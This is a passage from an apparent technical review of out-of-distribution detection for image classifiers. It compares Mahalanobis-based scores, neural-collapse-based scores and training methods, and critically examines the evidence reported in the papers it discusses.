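For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the FPR95 was 67.5% for softmax confidence and 45.5% for the Mahalanobis score. The paper's headline result is much better, at 3.6%, but it depends on two additions. One shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The other combines distances from several layers, using weights that a logistic regression learns from validation examples. Most later work uses the last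 feature vector alone, so the 45.5% result is a better guide to what distances to class means achieve.

The plain Mahalanobis score does worse when the unfamiliar images resemble the training data. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs to a network trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 0.749 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.801 for softmax confidence.

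They traced the problem to the number of directions that the distance adds up. The CIFAR-10 images stood out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, familiar and unfamiliar images were about equally far from the class means, so those terms added noise. With 500 such directions, the noise can easily hide a difference of 10 or 20 in the useful directions.

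Subtracting MD_0 removes most of this noise. In a direction where all the class means coincide, the variance within classes equals the overall variance, so that direction contributes equally to both distances and cancels. Ren and colleagues simulated data in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs differed in just one direction, and the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 1. In the CIFAR-100 test, it raised the AUROC to 0.810, slightly above that of softmax confidence.

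The relative score is a ratio of two densities, one for the nearest class and one for the training data as a whole, so it discards part of the density, as softmax does. If an input is unusual only in a direction where the class means coincide, the distances cancel and the relative score doesn't change, however far out the input lies.

The correction also matters less with better features. After fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.944 for the plain Mahalanobis score, 0.931 for the relative one and 0.923 for softmax confidence. On a task with bacterial DNA sequences, however, the plain score got worse with more training. Between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the plain score's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative score's AUROC at 500,000 steps was 0.690.

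### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

Müller and Hein investigated a puzzling difference between two strong ImageNet classifiers. They used the Mahalanobis score on NINCO, a set of photographs that belong to no ImageNet class. A vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy accepted 31.3% of the photographs, while SwinV2-B accepted 58.2% despite its higher accuracy of 87.1%.

The two networks differ in how well the Gaussian model fits their features. Almost all the points of a high-dimensional Gaussian lie near a sphere around its mean, so feature vectors that follow one should vary little in length. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's classes and compared their lengths with those of the real training features. The simulated lengths barely varied within a class, while the real ones varied widely both within and between classes and had a long tail. In the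 other network, the transformer that detected unfamiliar images well, the lengths behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts.

Suppose every class has variance 1 in each of 512 directions and a mean 15 units from the origin. A typical feature vector from a familiar class then has a squared distance of about 512 from its own class mean. An image that activated no features would lie at the origin, where the squared distance to each class mean is only 225, so it would look more typical than almost any real image.

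The Mahalanobis score often accepts plain images, such as all-black ones, as familiar because their feature vectors are short. Müller and Hein found the same pattern in photographs. In SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Detection improved when they lengthened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images and got worse when they shortened them.

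The variation in length also makes the shared covariance Σ a poor fit, both for classes with more spread, which need a wider Gaussian, and for classes with less, which need a narrower one. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, compared with 0.05 for the transformer with well-behaved lengths.

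As a remedy, Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. In SwinV2-B, this cut the deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the features closer to a Gaussian. The share of NINCO photographs accepted fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

Müller and Hein then compared detectors on their 44 ImageNet classifiers, using five collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over the collections. ViM is the strongest detector not based on Mahalanobis distance. It measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary, and treats that amount as the logit of an extra class. The last column shows results for a large vision transformer trained with "augreg", a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization.

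| Score | Average of 44 networks | SwinV2-B | ViT-L with augreg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 35.5% | 29.4% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| Nearest neighbor | 48.9% | 40.0% | 50.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 41.6% | 21.0% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 35.7% | 23.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 30.6% | 25.8% |
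| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 26.7% | 23.9% |

Mahalanobis++ was the best method for 30 of the 44 networks and beat the plain Mahalanobis score on 41. The three exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two augreg transformers. The feature lengths in those transformers already fit the Gaussian model, so scaling removed information without improving the fit.

Müller and Hein also ran 17 simple tests on artificial images, such as noise and similar patterns, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. With the plain Mahalanobis score, SwinV2-B failed 10 of the 17 tests, a ConvNeXtV2 network failed 5, and a transformer pretrained with CLIP failed 14. With Mahalanobis++, all three passed every test.

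On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. Müller and Hein suspect that the gain is smaller there because the plain score has fewer problems at that scale.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, which makes (1, 3) and (10, 30) identical. It therefore cannot reject an input whose features point in a typical direction but are a thousand times too long, even though the ability to reject such inputs is what made distances attractive in the first place. The method works well on photographs because the feature vectors of unfamiliar photographs differ from familiar ones mostly in direction, and because differences in length depend more on an image's class or contrast than on whether it is familiar.

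### Different networks, different winners

Averages over networks hide a lot of variation. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores to find out when each kind works. They tested VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned vision transformers. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by distance in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions.

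For each setting, they used statistical tests to find the group of scores that they couldn't distinguish from the best one, rather than naming a single winner.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding misclassified familiar images | Softmax-type scores | Softmax-type scores |
| Near unfamiliar images | Energy, maximum logit | No clear pattern |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error |
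| Far | CTM, fDBD, nearest-neighbor hybrid | Residual scores, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of a feature vector with the directions of the class means, and fDBD measures the vector's distance to the boundaries between classes. Reconstruction error and residual scores like ViM measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to its nearest training examples.

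Softmax confidence and related scores were thus best for finding mistakes on familiar images with both kinds of network. On the convolutional networks, scores that measure position in feature space improved relative to these scores as the unfamiliar images became less similar to the training data. This makes sense if the features of the more similar images lie close to the borders between classes, where logits are informative, and those of the less similar images lie elsewhere.

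Mahalanobis++ rarely reached the leading group on these smaller datasets, although it beat the plain score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformers. On ImageNet networks, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other score, while the plain score was best in 6%.

### Choosing a detector from the training features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suspected that neural collapse explains much of this variation. On a measure where 0 means the weight vectors align perfectly with the centered class means, VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13, and the transformers between 0.85 and 1.27. A score based on class means should work best when the features of familiar inputs cluster tightly around those means, while a residual score doesn't require this clustering.

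To test whether collapse can predict the right detector, they measured collapse in eight ways from each network's training features and weights. For each of the 22 scores, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from these measurements whether the score will be in the leading group. They fitted the regressions on VGG-13 networks and applied them to ResNet-18 networks, without using any unfamiliar images to make the predictions for the new networks. This produced a shortlist of about eight scores per network.

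They judged each shortlist by its regret, the gap between its best score and the best score among all 22. The score is AUGRC, the share of inputs that a system accepts but gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

| Choice of detector | Regret, near | Regret, middle | Regret, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTM for every network | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
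| Shortlist predicted from collapse | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Compared with a random shortlist, the predicted shortlist cut regret by 36% for near and middle images and 65% for far ones. This is a fairer estimate of what the collapse measurements contribute than the 55% to 80% reduction compared with CTM, the best fixed choice. A shortlist's regret counts only the best of its eight scores, and a user wouldn't know which one that is, so even a random shortlist beats CTM.

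The method also didn't carry over to very different networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. So far, collapse measurements help choose a detector only when the new network closely resembles the ones used to fit the predictor.

### Scores built on neural collapse

Other researchers use the geometry of neural collapse to design the score. In a fully collapsed network, each class's features, measured from the overall mean, point in the same direction as the class's weight vector. NCI measures how closely an input's centered feature vector aligns with the predicted class's weight vector, and also accounts for the feature vector's length. In the comparisons in *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), NCI has an average FPR95 of 57.4% on three ImageNet networks, against 66.4% for softmax confidence.

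NECO uses the fact that collapsed features occupy few directions. If P projects a feature vector onto the main directions of variation in the training features, the score is essentially

‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖

A value near 1 means that almost all of the feature vector lies in those directions. In Müller and Hein's comparison, NECO had an average FPR95 of 46.0% but ranked second on SwinV2-B, with 28.9%.

Kim and Yoon's own score, MahaVar, starts from an observation about all the class distances together. A familiar input is close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an unfamiliar input tends to be far from all of them. The distances of a familiar input therefore vary more from class to class. MahaVar adds this variance to the Mahalanobis++ score:

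−min_k MD_k(u) + α · Var_k[MD_k(u)], with u = z/‖z‖

In the simple case of neural collapse, every two class means are the same distance D apart. If an input lies exactly at one of them, its squared distance to that mean is 0 and its squared distances to the other K − 1 means are D², so the variance of the squared distances is D⁴(K − 1)/K². For an input equally far from all the means, the variance is zero. Kim and Yoon prove bounds for familiar features that lie near their class means, and give conditions under which every familiar input has a higher variance than an unfamiliar one.

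In the expansion of Mahalanobis distance, the part uᵀΣ⁻¹u is the same for every class, so it cancels from the new variance term, just as it cancels from softmax. The variance therefore equals four times the variance of the logits in the Gaussian model. MahaVar thus combines a measure of how near the closest mean is with a measure of how clearly one class stands out. The variance is a poor detector by itself, with an AUROC of 0.599 on ImageNet, probably because it contains no information about absolute distance.

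The combined score, MahaVar, does slightly better than Mahalanobis++ alone. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, it lowered the FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. Kim and Yoon chose α using held-out images from one of the unfamiliar collections in the test, so some of this gain may depend on having such images. The AUROC rose by about 0.012 on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but by only 0.003 on ViT-B. ViT-B has 768 features for 1,000 classes, which is too few for the symmetrical arrangement of class means that the theory assumes.

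### Combining two kinds of evidence

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) propose another combination in *CORE*. They split each feature vector into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class and a residual at right angles to it. For each class, they average the residuals of some training examples to get a typical direction. They then add the energy score to the cosine between an input's residual and the typical direction for its predicted class, after putting both on a common scale. An unfamiliar image may produce a high logit for "dog", but its residual is less likely to resemble those of real dogs.

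The residual can still affect the classifier's logits, so Yang and colleagues' description of it as the part of the feature vector that the classifier discards isn't quite right. In the three-class example, the original weight vector of class 2 is (0, 1), so the residual of (1, 3) is (1, 0). The logit of class 1 is 2, all of it from that residual. The energy score includes this logit, so the parts of the feature vector used by the energy score and the residual overlap. In two tests, the correlation between the two signals was 0.30 and 0.40, low enough for each to catch inputs that the other misses.

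The combined score, CORE, had the highest average AUROC of 17 scores over five pairs of network and training set. It averaged 0.849, compared with 0.836 for a Mahalanobis score on unit-length features and 0.806 for energy alone. CORE came first on all three ImageNet networks, but on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 it reached 0.821, compared with 0.877 for ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis score to a nearest-neighbor score.

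### No detector wins everywhere

None of these scores is best for every network and every kind of unfamiliar input, and the differences can be large. In Kim and Yoon's tests, ASH-S, a method that removes weak activations and rescales the rest before computing the logits, was among the best on ResNet-50, but its AUROC on Swin-B was 0.232, much worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10, MahaVar had a lower AUROC than the nearest-neighbor score (0.911 against 0.918) and a higher FPR95 than the energy score (45.6% against 39.8%).

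Detection performance also depends on how much training data the detector can use. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues gave each method about 1% of the ImageNet training images, or roughly 13 per class. On a vision transformer, the nearest-neighbor score had an AUROC of 0.448 with this subset and 0.778 with all the training images. CORE needs only one average direction per class, and its AUROC rose only from 0.843 to 0.851. The main comparison therefore understates how well the nearest-neighbor score would work for a user with the full training set.

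Unusual training examples can also weaken nearest-neighbor scores, because an unfamiliar image may lie close to one of them. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) move extreme feature values in the stored training set back towards the average. This lowered the nearest-neighbor score's FPR95 on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, by 5.65 percentage points. They classify iNaturalist as near to ImageNet, while Kim and Yoon classify it as far, so a claim that a detector works well on near or far images depends on whose classification it uses.

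Mahalanobis++ is the best-supported default for a large ImageNet classifier, though MahaVar and CORE may improve on it slightly. Softmax confidence is still better for catching wrong answers on familiar images. Anyone who has realistic examples of the unfamiliar inputs should test several scores on their own network, because a ranking from another network may not hold. Even the best combination of network and detector in Müller and Hein's comparison, a large pretrained transformer with Mahalanobis++, accepted 17.7% of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

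## What do tightly clustered features hide from a distance score?

A detector can only use what the feature vector contains. Pearce and colleagues estimated that overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features lowers AUROC more than poor scoring does. Li and colleagues argue that no score computed from a classifier's features can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

They argue that training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its own classes, so an unfamiliar input can share those features with a familiar one, however different the two look otherwise. For example, an airplane may pass as a cat or a dog if it matches whatever the network uses to tell cats from dogs. A distance score depends only on the features, so it can miss an unfamiliar input whose features are typical of a familiar class.

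Unfamiliar inputs can share the features of familiar ones, though this argument doesn't establish how often they do. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network classified 95% of its own test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis score separated those images from dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Almost anything that marks an image as an animal is enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, so the network didn't need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

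That test was chosen to be hard. In a broader one, Li and colleagues took features from four ImageNet classifiers and trained a linear classifier on labeled examples from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. Even this "oracle" made mistakes on new images from the harder collections. A nonlinear detector might avoid some of these errors, so Li and colleagues' term for them, "irreducible", is too strong. If the familiar features formed a ring with the unfamiliar ones in the middle, for example, a linear classifier would do no better than guessing, while distance to the ring would separate them perfectly. Still, the oracle beat all six standard scores they tried on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

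### Distances in the wrong directions

Even if the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, variation in other directions can hide it from a distance score, as Ren and colleagues found. To measure how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues pooled the features of familiar and unfamiliar images and found the directions in which they varied most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

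Anyone building a real detector would have to choose the directions without seeing the unfamiliar images, and directions that help with one collection may not help with another. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions computed with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but worsened it for textures and for iNaturalist's plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are meant to discount unhelpful directions using familiar data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they performed little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score for the transformers. The comparison doesn't include Mahalanobis++.

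A more accurate model of the familiar features wouldn't necessarily help either. In an example from Li and colleagues, a single feature follows a Gaussian with variance 1, centered at 0 for familiar inputs and at 2 for unfamiliar ones. The correct model of the familiar inputs is centered at 0, and distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the center far to the left makes the model badly wrong but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie to the right of familiar ones. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with the features of a ResNet-50. As they moved the covariance in the Mahalanobis score from its measured value towards the identity matrix, the model fitted ImageNet worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

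### Which differences should count?

The familiar data don't determine which directions matter. In the two-variable example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, x₂ has no bearing on the label, and whether a value of 1,000 should trigger a warning depends on what x₂ measures. If designers know that a difference is irrelevant, they can build a network that ignores it, just as convolutional networks largely ignore an object's position.

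Li and colleagues make a similar point about categories. Suppose half of the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds of the same animal equally common. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would rate every dog as 100 times rarer than every cat. This difference doesn't help a user who wants a warning about unfamiliar animals, such as horses.

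Ordinary training tends to discard whatever doesn't help to predict the label. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) show this for a linear extractor followed by a linear classifier, with the usual penalty on large weights. In the example above, a weight on x₂ would add to the penalty without improving the predictions. The best solution therefore sets that weight to zero, and the value of 1,000 has no effect on the features.

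A deep network may only shrink the irrelevant variable, in which case the choice of distance matters. Suppose x₂ has variance 1 among familiar inputs, the extractor multiplies it by a, and an unfamiliar input has x₂ = 5. The table shows how much x₂ adds to this input's squared distance from a class mean. The last column includes a constant of 0.01 added to the variance, as programs often do to keep the inverse of the covariance stable.

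| a | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance with 0.01 added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 24.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 25 | 0.25 |

Mahalanobis distance can recover a faint signal because it divides by the small variance, but the added constant limits how faint that signal can be. If a is exactly zero, there is no signal to recover.

### Does collapse improve detection?

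Neural collapse leaves more empty space between the clusters, and *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tries to use it. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, the midpoint between two class means is only 0.67 times as far from the overall mean as the class means are. *BootOOD* mixes the features of images from different classes to imitate unfamiliar inputs, then trains the network to place these mixtures closer to the overall mean. This helps only if real unfamiliar images also land between the clusters, whereas the dogs landed on a cluster.

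The most direct evidence in favor of collapse comes from Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They split the network's feature extractor into an encoder and a projector. In the encoder, a penalty keeps feature vectors apart, which weakens collapse. To strengthen collapse, the projector has two layers with weights frozen in the simplex arrangement and an output of length 1. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets, using the energy score for detection. They measured transfer by training a small classifier on the frozen features to name the new dataset's classes.

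In the table, NC1 is the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse.

| Network | Part | NC1 | Unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95) | Transfer error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
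| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In each network, the more collapsed part was better at detection and worse at transfer. The transfer result agrees with Hui and colleagues' findings. The detection result is harder to attribute to collapse, because the encoder and projector also differ in depth, scaling and training. Comparing projectors from different versions of the same network is more informative, and Harun and colleagues report such a comparison for VGG17.

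| Version of VGG17 | NC1 of projector | Unfamiliar images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Classifier weights frozen too | 0.088 | 69.5% |
| No penalty in the encoder | 0.260 | 67.5% |
| One projector layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Features not scaled to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.9% |

Across the ten VGG17 versions with published figures, the correlation between NC1 and the share of unfamiliar images accepted is only 0.07. The most collapsed version wasn't the best detector, and two versions with almost the same NC1 differed by 22 points. Some part of the design clearly helps, since an ordinary VGG17 accepted 94.9%, but these figures don't show that collapse is the reason.

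Every version wrongly accepted at least 98% of aircraft photographs, perhaps because one of the 100 familiar classes is "wing".

### The case against tight clusters

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite result for center loss, which adds a term to the cross-entropy that penalizes the distance between each training example's features and a center for its class. Tailoring, the retraining step that Hess and colleagues use for Gauss networks, minimizes almost the same quantity, so the result matters for their method too.

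Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without center loss. The detector scales the features to length 1 and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A small network combines this distance with the largest cosine to a class mean and the softmax entropy. Ray trained this network on CIFAR-10 images, house numbers from SVHN and random noise. The test used other SVHN images, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and more noise. The average AUROC was 0.937 with center loss and 0.948 without it. Accuracy was 93.4% with center loss and 93.1% without it.

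The difference is too small to support the claim in the paper's title. Ray repeated the version with center loss using five random seeds, and its AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945. The version without center loss ran only once. If center loss had no effect, that one run would still score higher than all five of the others one time in six.

Ray suggests that center loss squeezes the space between clusters, which brings unfamiliar inputs closer to the class means. But shrinking all the features by the same factor leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged, and tightening the clusters around fixed means increases the distance for a point between them. Center loss would bring unfamiliar images closer by this measure only if it pulled them in more strongly than familiar ones, which Ray didn't measure. The other suggestion, that very tight clusters make the covariance hard to invert reliably, is plausible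 but also untested.

Yang and colleagues offer stronger evidence from networks whose classes all come from one visual domain, such as satellite images, tissue slides or photographs of food. Features that mark an image as a tissue slide don't help tell one tissue from another, so a network can lose them in training without classifying less accurately. In six of their eight datasets, the variance of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features was concentrated in about as many directions as there were classes.

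Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with two alternatives. The first, supervised contrastive training, pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. The second uses DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a broad collection of images, as a teacher. They removed the directions that separate the class means from the teacher's features, then trained the ResNet-50 both to classify images and to predict what remained of those features. The teacher is needed only during training.

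Here FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The table gives averages over the eight datasets, for images from other domains and for classes held out from the same domain.

| Training | Mahalanobis, other domains | Mahalanobis, held-out classes | Nearest neighbor, other domains | Nearest neighbor, held-out classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
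| Ordinary | 25.6% | 70.1% | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| Supervised contrastive | 32.0% | 80.8% | 44.4% | 64.7% |
| With DINOv2 as teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% | 22.7% | 68.4% |
| DINOv2 alone | 1.1% | 81.2% | – | – |

Contrastive training made three of the four results worse, while the teacher improved all four. With the teacher, the effective number of directions over which the variance spread also rose, from 8.1 to 15.9 for satellite images and from 4.5 to 47.0 for yoga poses. But the teacher also brings in knowledge from many other images, so the gain doesn't come only from weaker collapse.

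Yang and colleagues prove that distance scores barely react to a change of domain if both familiar and unfamiliar features have almost no length outside the main directions. They found that this condition holds only in part. In the six strongly collapsed datasets, unfamiliar images had more length outside those directions than familiar ones in 28 of 30 tests. This may be why the Mahalanobis score, which gives extra weight to directions with little variance, did much better on other domains than softmax confidence, which wrongly flagged 51.3% of familiar images.

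### Do the results really conflict?

Normalization doesn't explain why Ray's results disagree with those of Harun and colleagues, because both scale features to length 1, and Ray does so with and without center loss. The difference Ray reports may be due to chance. The choice of layer explains part of Harun and colleagues' result, since comparing the same layer across versions removes most of the apparent benefit of collapse. They also use an energy score, which measures something different from a distance.

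The training data are the most likely reason Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Harun and colleagues. A network needs far more features to separate 100 varied ImageNet classes than to separate six kinds of tissue, and many unfamiliar objects also activate those ImageNet features, each in its own way. But nobody has varied the dataset while holding the network, layer and score fixed, so this remains a guess.

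NC1 also describes only the familiar images, not where a network maps unfamiliar ones. Two networks can have equally tight clusters even if one maps unfamiliar dog images into its cat cluster and the other maps them into the empty space between classes.

### Ways to keep more of the input

Pretraining on a broad collection of images gives a network features that its final task does not require. Li and colleagues find that this helps, but slowly. They tested twelve networks of increasing size on ImageNet-OOD, up to a very large DINOv2 model. Even with that model's features, the linear oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and the standard scores did worse. Some of the gains from pretraining also come from having seen the test images, because ImageNet-OOD is drawn from the larger version of ImageNet, and networks pretrained on that version improved suddenly on it.

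In Yang and colleagues' results, DINOv2's features before fine-tuning recognized other domains almost perfectly but recognized held-out classes poorly. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the single-domain data lowered the false-alarm rate on held-out classes from 81.2% to 68.3%, but raised the rate on other domains from 1.1% to 22.3%.

Regularizers such as the gradient penalty and spectral normalization try to stop the extractor from discarding differences between inputs. Li and colleagues don't test them, but preserving more of the input would reduce one of their two objections and worsen the other. Unfamiliar features become less likely to coincide with familiar ones, but the distance also includes more irrelevant directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer too, since a network forced to represent x₂ may have more difficulty learning the label. The teacher used by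 Yang and colleagues is more selective, because it preserves the differences that a broadly trained network represents rather than all differences between pixels.

Earlier layers may also hold some of the discarded information, because they respond to texture and color as well as to classes. When Ray removed an earlier layer's features from the version with center loss, the AUROC for SVHN fell from 0.916 to 0.899, while that for CIFAR-100 hardly changed. This fits the idea that early layers help with changes in appearance, but the result again comes from a single run, and the difference is close to the variation between seeds. Li and colleagues don't test this either. Their point about irrelevant directions still applies, since someone has to choose each layer's weight, and the best weights may depend on the unfamiliar images.

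Outlier exposure shows the network examples of unfamiliar images during training. The loss is

cross-entropy on familiar images + α × cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the network's output on outliers

where α sets the weight of the second term. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most of their unfamiliar datasets, though not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on new or corrupted images of the familiar classes. For many users that is a bad trade, because they would rather have a noisy photograph of a cat classified correctly than flagged.

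Adding a separate class for outliers has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Wang and colleagues make artificial outliers instead of using real ones, and report better detection than post-hoc scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. But they make these outliers by mixing features that the network already computes for familiar images. If the network has never learned what distinguishes a dog from a cat, no mixture of its cat, airplane and truck features will contain that difference.
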